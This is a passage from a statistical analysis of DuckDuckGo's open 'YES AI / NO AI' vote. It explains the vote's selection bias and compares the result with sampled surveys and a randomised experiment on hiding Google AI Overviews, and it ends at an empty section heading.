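The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of the error. It assumes that each person counts once and that the recorded answers accurately reflect voters' views. DuckDuckGo's vote may violate both assumptions, since some people may have voted repeatedly and "NO AI" meant different things to different voters. The formula therefore covers only the error that comes from who voted.

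To apply it to the vote, suppose that the population is 270 million people, roughly the number of adults in the United States, and that exactly half would say No. The population is an assumption, because the vote was open worldwide and DuckDuckGo never defined whom the vote was meant to represent.

With 175,354 votes, f is about 0.00065 and √((1 − f)/f) is about 39.2. Multiplying by a σ of 0.5 gives 19.6. If the true share is 50% and the published share is 90%, the error is 0.40, so ρ has to be 0.40 ÷ 19.6, or about 0.02.

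The correlation is only 0.02, which would normally seem negligible, because hardly anyone voted. In this example, about one in 855 No supporters and one in 7,700 Yes supporters took part, so nearly everyone on both sides did not vote. Meng shows that a low response rate also limits how high the correlation can go. The maximum here is about 0.0255, which would require every voter to be a No supporter. A 90% No vote requires four-fifths of that maximum. In a random sample from a population this large, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006.

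The effective sample size is the size of a random sample that would typically have the same error. In an evenly divided population, a random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5 ÷ √n, which equals 0.40 when n is about 1.6. So if the true No share was 50%, the 175,354 votes were about as informative as the answers of one or two people chosen at random. A random sample of 100 people would typically have been wrong by five points.

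The effective sample size is about 1.6 whether the population is 270 million or the 100 million people who DuckDuckGo says use its search engine, because it depends only on the spread of opinion and the size of the error. The required correlation rises to about 0.034 with the smaller population.

The key assumption is that the true No share is 50%, and the ballot provides no way to check it. Meng points out that nobody can estimate ρ from the sample, because everyone in the sample answered. Researchers can calculate ρ only when they learn the true figure some other way, as they do after an election.

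In a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to show up in the data as his supporters. Even a correlation that small would make answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

The same correlation would bias DuckDuckGo's vote more, because a much smaller share of the assumed population answered. If that population were evenly divided, the correlation would shift the result by about 10 points, compared with about 2.5 points in Meng's example. DuckDuckGo's ballot was also open to anyone and spread among opponents of AI, so it was probably much more biased than an academic election survey.

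### The same calculation in terms of turnout

The bias is easier to judge as a difference in turnout. The ratio of No to Yes votes equals the ratio of No to Yes supporters, multiplied by how many times as likely No supporters were to vote as Yes supporters. The published vote ratio was nine to one, so each possible true share of No supporters implies a particular difference in turnout.

| True No share | How many times as likely No supporters were to vote | Effective sample size |
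|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | under 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 66% | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 3 | 8.3 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 51 |
| 90% | 1 | 175,354 |

The 90% represents the opinion of a wider population only if the two sides were equally likely to vote, and even Weinberg did not think they were.

Even a modest difference in turnout removes most of the information in the vote. If the true No share was 85%, the published figure was only five points too high, but the vote was still no more accurate than a random sample of 51 people.

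Turnout ratios from three to nine, which correspond to true No shares from 75% down to 50%, seem plausible for a ballot that went viral on one side of the argument. A ratio of 21 seems high for the whole vote but is possible, since the 96% No share before the launch would imply a ratio of 24 among the earliest voters if the population were evenly divided.

Statisticians can often reduce selection bias by weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. DuckDuckGo did not ask for these details. Weighting by the geographic tallies Weinberg described could have corrected for having too many voters from one place, but not for opponents of AI being keener to vote than their neighbours.

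### Earlier large surveys that were wrong

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed out about ten million ballots, got more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would comfortably beat President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with about 61% of the vote.

A more recent case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when several organisations were surveying Americans about vaccination. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 *Nature* paper by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, examined survey estimates of how many adults had received a first dose between 9 January and 19 May of that year. The researchers could check each survey's estimates against data on the doses actually given, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal health agency, was compiling.

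The largest survey, which the Delphi research group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 in each wave. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14, according to a summary by Jesus College, Oxford, where one of the paper's authors teaches. *Are We There Yet?* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, also describes the third survey, by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos. That survey had only about 1,000 respondents but gave reliable estimates.

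By the formula for effective sample size, the extra responses added little accuracy. An error of 17 points is typical of a random sample of at most nine people, and an error of 14 points of at most 13. Yet the usual margin of error for 250,000 responses is about 0.2 points, so readers had good reason to think the Facebook survey was extremely precise.

Unlike DuckDuckGo's vote, these surveys had a defined population, American adults, and organisers who chose whom to invite. They also asked about a fact that most people know about themselves, yet the two larger surveys were wrong by 14 points or more. Turning an even split into DuckDuckGo's result would take a larger error, of 40 points, but DuckDuckGo invited nobody in particular and the link spread fastest among people on one side.

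### What the count does establish

The number of No votes is a count, so it has no sampling error. Ninety percent of the total in the results text that audience_mem shared is about 158,000, though because the percentage is rounded, the count could be anywhere from 156,900 to 158,700. Some people may have voted more than once, but unless repeat voting was very heavy, well over 100,000 people told a technology company that they were against AI in some sense.

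The vote is enough to show that some anti-AI sentiment exists, whether or not the voters were typical. On the March podcast, Weinberg imagined a listener who still doubted that there was any, and he replied that there was. Similarly, the signatures on a petition show that at least that many people support a demand, but they don't measure what everyone else thinks.

However, the count sets only a tiny minimum for the whole population. In the 270 million example, the vote alone would allow the share of people opposed to AI to be anywhere from 0.06%, if none of the people who did not vote opposed it, to 99.99%, if all of them did. Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the people who did not vote.

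The count is more useful as a sign of demand for a product. Even if every No vote came from a different DuckDuckGo user, they would be only about 0.16% of the 100 million users the company claims. But the No-AI page presumably costs little to run, so 158,000 interested people could easily justify it. A vote is still weak evidence that someone would use the page, because voting took one click, while changing a default search engine takes more effort and affects every later search.

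The ballot was equally open to people who like AI, but only about 17,500 Yes votes arrived in 11 days, despite billboards, press coverage and a running total that showed Yes losing badly. Either people who like AI were much less common among those who saw the link, or they cared much less about being counted. Both are probably true, and the vote cannot show how much each contributed. The difference in motivation matters to a company worried about complaints or departing customers, because people who feel strongly are more likely to act.

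### Would users of other search engines lean the same way?

Some people who discussed the result online argued that users of other search engines would also lean towards No. They reasoned that the keenest AI users now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and have largely stopped using search engines. The people who still use Google or Bing would then be more opposed to AI than the public as a whole, even if they split less heavily than nine to one.

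The reasoning is sound, but the effect is probably modest. Suppose the public is evenly divided and a fifth of the people who favour AI have stopped using search engines. The No share among the remaining search users would be about 56%. For it to reach 90%, about 89% of the people who favour AI would have to stop using search engines. That is hard to reconcile with the more than a billion people who were using Google's AI Overviews by March 2025, although using them does not prove that someone likes them. Many people also use both chatbots and search engines, so they still count as search users.

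For a search company, an effect of this kind would not be an error, because it needs to know what its remaining users want when it decides what to put on its results page. The opinions of people who have left matter mainly if the company hopes to win them back.

TweakTown expected Google's users to answer very differently from DuckDuckGo's. That is plausible, since many people use Google because it came with their browser or phone. It is also compatible with the argument about chatbots, because search users in general could be more opposed to AI than the public even if Google's users are less opposed than DuckDuckGo's.

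If TweakTown is right about Google's users, and DuckDuckGo's own users split about evenly, then fewer than half of Google's users would have chosen "NO AI". This conclusion is far from secure because it depends on a journalist's guess and a founder's recollection. But it concerns each search engine's users specifically, and the public vote did not separate them from other voters.

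## What sampled surveys find about AI answers in search

In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2026, 77% of American adults said they came across AI answers, which Pew calls "AI summaries", in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Pew had asked the same question a year earlier. Over the year, the share who saw AI answers often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59%, and the share who were not sure fell from 13% to 9%. Eddy suggests that AI answers became more common, that people noticed them more, or both. Marketing firms that count AI Overviews also recorded an increase, so at least part of the change is probably due to AI answers becoming more common.

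Pew surveyed 5,166 adults between 24 and 30 August, nearly all of them online, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. To recruit its standing panel, Pew draws home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list, writes to those households and invites the adult with the next birthday to join (Wang and Reed, *Methodology*, 2026). Of the panel members it contacted for this survey, 92% took part. But most households never respond to the first invitation, and many members later drop out. Counting those losses, the response rate is 3%.

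Pew's samples can differ from the public, for example if people who join panels are more comfortable with technology. But panel members sign up to answer questions on many subjects, so their feelings about AI probably have little effect on whether they take part, whereas feelings about AI were the main reason to take part in DuckDuckGo's vote.

### How many people read AI answers

Google shows AI Overviews whether or not users want them, so reading one is a slightly better sign of interest than seeing one. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, about three weeks after the vote closed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% said they "ever read" AI summaries "at the top of a search engine result", 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. The share who read them was 72% among adults under 30 and 38% among those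 aged 65 and over, according to *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

People can answer yes to an "ever" question after a single AI answer. The polling company Morning Consult (2025) instead asked 2,208 American adults, from 16 to 18 May 2025, what they did in a typical search. In that survey, 31% used an AI answer as often as they scrolled to the ordinary results, 18% usually used the AI answer but sometimes scrolled further, and 10% used only the AI answer. Together, these groups made up 58% of adults (the individual figures add up to 59% because of rounding). The other 42% relied on AI answers less or not at all.

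In an online YouGov survey of 1,167 American adults on 27 February 2025, 38% said they read AI answers in at least half of their searches, while 36% said they skipped them and went straight to the ordinary results. About a quarter said they compared the AI answer with the links below it, and 17% said they checked its sources. Google has greatly expanded AI Overviews since then, so habits may have changed.

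### Usefulness, trust and the default setting

Most people who see AI answers find them somewhat useful rather than very useful. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes a survey of 5,153 adults from 18 to 24 August 2025, five months before the vote. Among those who had seen AI answers, 20% found the information extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not useful at all. In the same group, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or none. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers.

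YouGov found that 52% of all adults thought AI answers were at least somewhat helpful. Pew's figure was 72%, but it covers only people who had seen AI answers. In August 2025 about 74% of adults said they saw them at least rarely, and 72% of that group is about 53% of all adults, which is close to YouGov's result.

YouGov also asked people to compare AI answers with traditional search results. A third considered the AI answers less trustworthy, and about a fifth considered them more trustworthy.

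YouGov's question about the default setting came closest to the issue DuckDuckGo was campaigning on. It was answered by adults, 21% of whom thought search engines should present results as AI answers by default, compared with 51% of young men in cities. The other 79% of adults did not necessarily want AI answers removed. Some may have been undecided, and others may have accepted an AI answer above the links but not in place of them.

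Since 52% of adults found AI answers helpful and only 21% wanted them as the default, at least 31% found them helpful but did not want them as the default. DuckDuckGo's ballot had no option for these people. A search engine that showed AI answers on request would suit many of them, and so might one that kept the links prominent.

None of these results shows what share of people would turn AI answers off if they could. They also cover only the United States, while DuckDuckGo's vote was open to anyone in the world.

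### Opinions about AI in general

Surveys about AI in general are also relevant because the ballot did not mention search. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Only 3% named search engines. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Someone who came across "YES AI" and "NO AI" away from a search page could easily have been thinking of something other than search.

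Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of American adults expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expect more good than harm and 11% gave no opinion. Interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults on randomly dialled landline and mobile numbers from 19 to 23 March, and the margin of error was 3.3 points.

In April 2025, 44% of respondents to the same question expected more harm than good, 38% expected more good than harm and 18% had no opinion, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026). The share expecting more harm has since grown, while the share expecting more good fell by four points and the share with no opinion fell by seven.

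People also used AI more as their opinion of it got worse. The share who had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% over the same 11 months. Only 27% of respondents in 2026 said they had never used AI tools, and another 4% did not answer. Even if everyone in those two groups expected AI to do more harm than good, at least 24% of adults must have used it while expecting the same. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans were sending a warning but not rejecting AI outright.

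Responses to Pew's long-running question on concern and excitement about AI are more lopsided. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to SSRS, which interviews Pew's panel. Another 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

Excluding people who were equally concerned and excited, 85% were mainly concerned. If only the concerned and excited groups had voted, concerned people would have needed to be only about 1.6 times as likely to vote as excited people to produce a 90% majority. DuckDuckGo's vote may have worked partly like this, because people with mixed feelings had less reason to take part. But people who are concerned about AI would not necessarily vote No. Quinnipiac found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, including many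 who use it.

By contrast, a survey by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found that more respondents were excited about AI (40%) than concerned (23%), while 35% felt both (Axios, *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, whereas only 34% of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots several times a week or more. Fathom's sample may have included too many regular users, although "AI" is also a broader term than "chatbots".

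Answers may also depend on the period a question covers, since people may value what AI does now and still worry about its future effects. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank whose survey DuckDuckGo cited when it announced the vote, asked whether the overall impact of various technologies on society was positive or negative. In the results Weinberg quoted, positive answers about AI exceeded negative ones by 8 percentage points, compared with 7 for social media and 67 for the internet. But when Pew asked in February 2026 about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative, 16% expected it to be positive, and 31% expected an equal mixture.

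### Why people object

Jobs were the most common concern in Searchlight's survey, at 42%, followed by privacy at 35% and misinformation at 33%. Other surveys found larger shares when they asked about each subject separately:

- **Jobs:** 70% of adults in Quinnipiac University's survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Far fewer worried about themselves. Only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.
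- **Privacy:** 71% of adults told Pew in February 2026 that the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected it to become more secure.
- **Accuracy:** 76% told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever.
- **Electricity and water:** 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of these opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use.
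- **Control:** 47% thought the people and organisations leading AI development did not represent their interests. Only 5% thought they did, and most of the rest said they did not know enough to judge.

People's reasons for avoiding AI may differ from their reasons for disapproving of it. Gottfried and colleagues gave the 2,502 people in Pew's February survey who did not use chatbots a list of five possible reasons, which did not include job losses. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of the information chatbots provide for 45%, not knowing how to use chatbots for 29%, and fear of other people's judgement for 3%.

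Worry is common among regular users too. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Half of respondents said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. The share who were angry about it had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. The researchers used quotas to match the population on traits such as age and race instead of selecting people at random, so the results depend more on weighting than Pew's do.

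In Pew's February survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to read AI answers, but 48% of them expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

### Weinberg's division into thirds

Weinberg estimated that a third of Americans actively use AI, a third use it occasionally and a third never use it. His estimate combines sources that measured different things. The table below lists the three sources he cited, followed by others that provide a check on it.

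| Source and what it measured | Active | Occasional | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight, AI tools such as ChatGPT | 30% a few times a month or more | 29% once a month or less | about 42% |
| Gallup, Generation Z only, 2026 | 50% more often than monthly | 31% monthly or every few months | 19% |
| Datos, visits from desktop devices, June 2025 | 21% ten or more a month | 17% one to nine a month | 62% |
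| Gottfried and colleagues, chatbots, February 2026 | 34% several times a week or more | 15% less often | 51% |
| NORC, personal use, November 2025 | 37% weekly or more | 26% less often | 38% |
| Rutgers, major AI tools, summer 2026 | 27% daily | 45% less often, or only tried | 28% |

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which Weinberg did not cite, matches his division into thirds most closely. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,090 adults about how often they used AI for personal activities. Searchlight's figures also fit fairly well.

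The other sources fit less well. Gallup's figures cover only young people, who use AI more than older people do. Datos counted devices, so it missed anyone who uses AI on a phone and counted a person's work and home computers separately. Weinberg also cited Microsoft's estimate that about 30% of working-age Americans use AI, and added that about 70% do not. But Microsoft counted only people who spent at least 90 minutes a month on AI services, so Weinberg's 70% includes people who used them for less time than that.

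The size of the "never" group is the least certain part of his estimate. It ranges from 28% to 51% in the surveys of all adults, and Quinnipiac's figure is 27%. Much of the difference comes from how the surveys define use. Pew asked whether people use chatbots now, while Rutgers asked whether they had ever used a major AI tool, so someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a non-user for Pew but a user for Rutgers.

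Weinberg defined AI as generative AI used through a chat interface, which leaves out AI answers in search. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults read AI answers and 49% used chatbots, so at least 11% read AI answers without using a chatbot. Some of the people Weinberg describes as never using AI may read AI answers whenever they search.

Weinberg also wrote that AI use had not changed much over the previous six months to a year, a claim that is harder to defend. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who used AI for research rose by 14 points in the 11 months to March 2026. Pew found that the share of adults who used ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in about a year, though Pew changed the question slightly.

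His company offers both AI and a way to avoid it, so it benefits from this picture of a divided public. Readers therefore have reason to check his choice of evidence, but NORC's independent survey supports the rough division. He attributes limited use both to concerns about AI and to doubts about its usefulness. Pew's findings fit both explanations, since majorities of people who do not use chatbots gave lack of interest and concern about personal information as major reasons.

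### DuckDuckGo's survey on privacy

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem*, published on 25 August 2026, reports a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults on AI and privacy. Unlike the vote, the survey covered a defined population, asked about particular practices and let people say how strongly they felt.

The survey found that 58% of people were uncomfortable with AI companies using their conversations to train AI, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. It also let DuckDuckGo compare groups of respondents, which the vote did not. Among people who used AI, 32% had told a chatbot something that they kept from people they trusted, compared with 56% of chatbot users who called themselves AI enthusiasts.

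The survey was still useful publicity for Duck.ai, which does not use chats for training. DuckDuckGo presented the discomfort as people's reaction to having just learned what most AI companies do, and telling respondents about such practices can make them more critical. Even so, the 58% was 32 points lower than the No share in the vote.

### How far the surveys are from 90%

The gap between a survey result and the vote depends on which survey answer counts as a No. The table uses the answer least favourable to AI in each case. YouGov's question about the default setting comes closest to the vote's 90%, but many people could reject AI answers as the default and still want them available. The other results are 32 to 62 points below the vote.

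| Question | Sample | Least favourable answer | Points below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI answers in search** | | | |
| Should they be the default? | YouGov, 1,167 adults, February 2025 | Up to 79% did not think so | At least 11 |
| Are they as trustworthy as ordinary results? | YouGov, same survey | 33% less trustworthy | 57 |
| What do you do in a typical search? | Morning Consult, 2,208 adults, May 2025 | 42% rely on them little or not at all | 48 |
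| Do you trust them? | Pew Research Center, people who had seen them, August 2025 | 46% little or not at all | 44 |
| Are they useful? | Pew Research Center, same group | 28% not too useful or not at all | 62 |
| Do you ever read them? | Gottfried and colleagues, 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 30% no | 60 |
| **AI in general** | | | |
| What will it do in your daily life? | Quinnipiac University, 1,397 adults, March 2026 | 55% more harm than good | 35 |
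| How will it affect society over 20 years? | Gottfried and colleagues, 5,119 adults, February 2026 | 40% negatively | 50 |
| Are you more concerned or excited? | SSRS, 3,488 adults, June 2026 | 52% more concerned | 38 |
| Are you comfortable with companies training AI on chats? | DuckDuckGo, nearly 2,000 adults, August 2026 | 58% uncomfortable | 32 |

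## What experiments show when AI answers are added or removed

People's stated opinions of AI answers may not match what they do when they see one. A survey respondent has to sum up many searches from memory and may think first of the worst answer they have seen. During a search, someone who objects to AI answers on principle can still read the one at the top of the page because they just want to know when a shop closes.

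Usage figures can also mislead, because Google shows AI Overviews by default. High readership may reflect their placement more than demand for them. A better test is a randomised experiment, in which researchers show AI answers to some people, hide them from others, and compare the two groups.

### Hiding AI Overviews from Google users

Agarwal and Sen ran such an experiment from 7 January to 10 February 2026, a period that included all 11 days of DuckDuckGo's vote. Participants installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing and could alter Google's results page before they saw it.

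The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening survey and 1,065 reached the main study. The researchers excluded 19 people whose job was rating Google's search results. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the study's advance registration, gives a target of about 1,500 participants. It also includes a calculation that 125 per group would be enough to detect a five-point change in clicks, so the shortfall matters little for that result.

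Software randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group, of 396 people, saw Google as usual. For the second group, of 374, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the third group, of 295, to AI Mode whenever they searched. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview to someone in the second group, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without one.

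The table gives the results from the paper's April 2026 draft. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to another website, and a zero-click search is a search with no organic clicks.

| | Normal Google | AI Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% | – |
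| **All searches** | | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Zero-click searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| **Ratings out of 5 after two weeks** | | | |
| Satisfaction and quality of information | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Ease of finding information | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

AI Overviews reduced organic clicks by 38% on the searches that triggered them and made those searches a third more likely to end without a click. In a summary of their June revision, Agarwal and Sen reported a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches.

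Two checks support the conclusion that AI Overviews caused the difference. First, on pages without an AI Overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times per search). Second, the researchers swapped the groups after the first two weeks. Clicks fell among people who began seeing AI Overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

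The effect came almost entirely from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding those raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding the ones further down made no difference. But Google chooses the position, so searches with an Overview at the top may differ in other ways from searches with one further down. In the revised paper, the effect appeared in searches for information, but there was no measurable change when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something.

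People who were wary of AI also clicked less when an AI Overview appeared. Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were with AI tools on a scale from 1 to 5. AI Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 0.27 per search among those who answered 4 or 5, and by about 0.15 among everyone else. The less comfortable group relied on AI Overviews less but still often stopped at Google's answer.

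### Satisfaction without AI Overviews

After two weeks, participants rated their experience of Google Search. The researchers had already paid them and told them their answers would not affect the payment. Average ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it were virtually identical whether or not participants had seen AI Overviews.

The revised paper calls these results "precisely estimated nulls", according to PPC Land. Across the two groups, 713 people stayed active for the full two weeks, and about 90% of active participants completed the survey, which gives roughly 640 responses. If individual ratings typically varied by about one point, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.15 points. The survey would almost certainly have detected a difference of half a point, but it could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a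 point.

Over 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change to their search page or were not sure. The researchers read the comments of those who were unsure and found that none had worked out what the extension did. Google shows no AI Overview on most searches, so people had little reason to find a missing one odd.

The change was also small compared with participants' overall use of Google. People in the normal group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, about 41 of which would have triggered an AI Overview. Hiding the AI Overviews led to only seven or eight more organic clicks per person. Visiting that few extra websites over two weeks may not be enough to change how someone rates a search engine.

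In Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, a podcast interview with both researchers, Agarwal suggested that people use AI Overviews mainly because they are prominent. In his view, an Overview at the top catches people's attention and answers their question, so they don't click, but they are equally happy to visit the links when it is missing and don't miss it. He also warned that the survey may have missed small gains in convenience, because people might appreciate a quick answer but have forgotten it two weeks later.

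### What "no measurable change" can support

Ratings from Google users who lost AI Overviews for two weeks are consistent with the feature having a small benefit, a small annoyance or no effect. They don't fit a strong desire for AI Overviews, which should have made search seem worse without them, or serious harm to users' searches, which should have made it seem better.

The averages could also hide a disagreement. If a fifth of participants liked search slightly better without AI Overviews and another fifth liked it slightly less, the average would stay the same. But someone with strong feelings about AI Overviews would probably notice when they disappeared, and hardly anyone did, so strong feelings on either side were probably rare among these participants.

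Random assignment makes the study's groups comparable, but it does not make the participants typical of the public. All of them still used Google as their main search engine, so the study excluded people who disliked AI Overviews enough to move to DuckDuckGo. It probably also included few people who take nearly all their questions to a chatbot. Participants had agreed to let researchers track their browsing for money, which many of the privacy-minded people who discussed DuckDuckGo's ballot would presumably refuse to do. The study's browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so the results may not apply to phones, where an AI Overview fills more of the screen.

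The ratings also covered only the search experience, so they would not reflect objections to AI over jobs, electricity use or consent. The extension gave participants no choice, and most never knew anything had changed, so the experiment cannot show how many people would use an off switch.

Two weeks is also too short to reveal some effects. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past AI Overviews, which would return some clicks to websites, or that Google might move towards AI Mode, which would take more away. If websites lose two-fifths of their clicks on these searches and publish less as a result, search would eventually get worse for users too, but they wouldn't notice within two weeks.

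### Sending every search to AI Mode

People sent to AI Mode were much more likely than the others to uninstall the extension. Many tried to get around AI Mode by installing other extensions that add "udm=14" to a Google search address, which brings up the plain page of web links. The researchers counted anyone who did this as having dropped out.

PPC Land reports that people who stayed in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than people using normal Google, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left, so the average reaction of everyone assigned to it was likely worse. These differences show that the survey could detect a large change in experience, which makes the flat ratings in the other two groups more believable.

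Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people dropped out. The results also reflect being forced to use AI Mode more than they reflect AI Mode itself, because the extension sent every search there, even when someone just wanted to reach a bank's website. People who open AI Mode when they have a complicated question may like it very much. A fairer test would let participants choose between AI Mode and the ordinary page for each search and record how often they chose each.

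### Google's account

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in the *Q1 2026 earnings call* that people "love our AI experiences" and were returning to Search more often. In July, Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that people were adopting AI Overviews and AI Mode as a single search experience. By Google's count, AI Overviews already had more than two billion users in July 2025.

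Alphabet released its latest figures on 28 October 2026. Searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, and Pichai credited Google's investments in AI, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue from Search and related services rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion. Pichai also said that queries in AI Mode were about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

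Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) states that AI Overviews "drive meaningful query growth", especially among younger people. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in how often people searched, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out such growth. Over two weeks, people without AI Overviews made about five fewer searches than the normal group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17. AI Overviews could therefore have increased searching by 5% or more, or reduced it. Google also describes a gradual effect, as people learn what they can ask, and a two-week experiment would capture little of that.

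Even if Google is right about growth, more searches may not mean happier users. A person may search again because the first answer was interesting or because it was useless. The total also grows when Google gains users or when people find new uses for search unrelated to AI. Use of AI Mode is better evidence of demand than use of AI Overviews, since people normally have to choose it, and longer queries there suggest that they ask it different things. Google could answer many of these questions by publishing its own experiments, which Agarwal assumes it has run on a far larger scale than outsiders can.

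Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has also defended AI Overviews by saying that they reduce "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon almost at once. If that were the main effect, hiding AI Overviews should have raised the share of such visits. Search Engine Journal reports that about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, with or without AI Overviews. Time spent on the websites did not differ measurably either. Sen told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the extension could not record.

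### Searches that end without a click

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, without changing anyone's search page. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. On pages with an AI Overview, they clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

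These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because searches that produce AI Overviews differ in kind from those that don't. A person who asks a simple factual question may be less likely to click, whatever the page shows. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits, and the differences remained. They had to reconstruct the results pages by repeating the searches on 10 and 11 April, so they probably sometimes misjudged whether the original page had an AI Overview. Google dismissed Pew's findings as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

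In Agarwal and Sen's normal Google group, people clicked 40% less on searches with an AI Overview than on searches without one. That is close to the 38% fall the researchers found by hiding AI Overviews at random, so differences between the searches did not distort the comparison much, at least in that sample. This rough check makes Pew's finding, which rests on the same kind of comparison, more credible. The two studies counted clicks differently, though, so their click rates are not directly comparable.

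Neither study shows whether a search without a click succeeded. A person may leave because the AI Overview answered the question or because they gave up. Search engineers call the first case "good abandonment", and it is hard to recognise from behaviour alone.

To measure whether searches succeeded, Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing, had trained judges review complete search sessions, including screen recordings (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*). The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click as successes and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click as failures. Microsoft deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these percentages do not describe searches in general. They do show that counting every search without a click as a success, or every one as a failure, would be badly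 wrong.

The team then trained a model to make the same judgement automatically. It classifies a search without a click as a likely success if the person spent some time on the results page, did not scroll far and did not rephrase the query in a way that suggested difficulty. The model scored 0.68 on these searches, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Microsoft's earlier rule had scored 0.45. The judges were also inferring success from recordings, because nobody asked the searchers whether they had found what they wanted.

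The satisfaction survey is the best available evidence of whether the extra zero-click searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were successful. If all of them had failed, people with AI Overviews would have had about seven more failed searches in two weeks than people without, and might have rated Google lower. Both groups gave the same ratings, so most of these searches probably gave people an answer they were content with. The ratings don't show whether those answers were correct.

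### AI answers on smaller search engines

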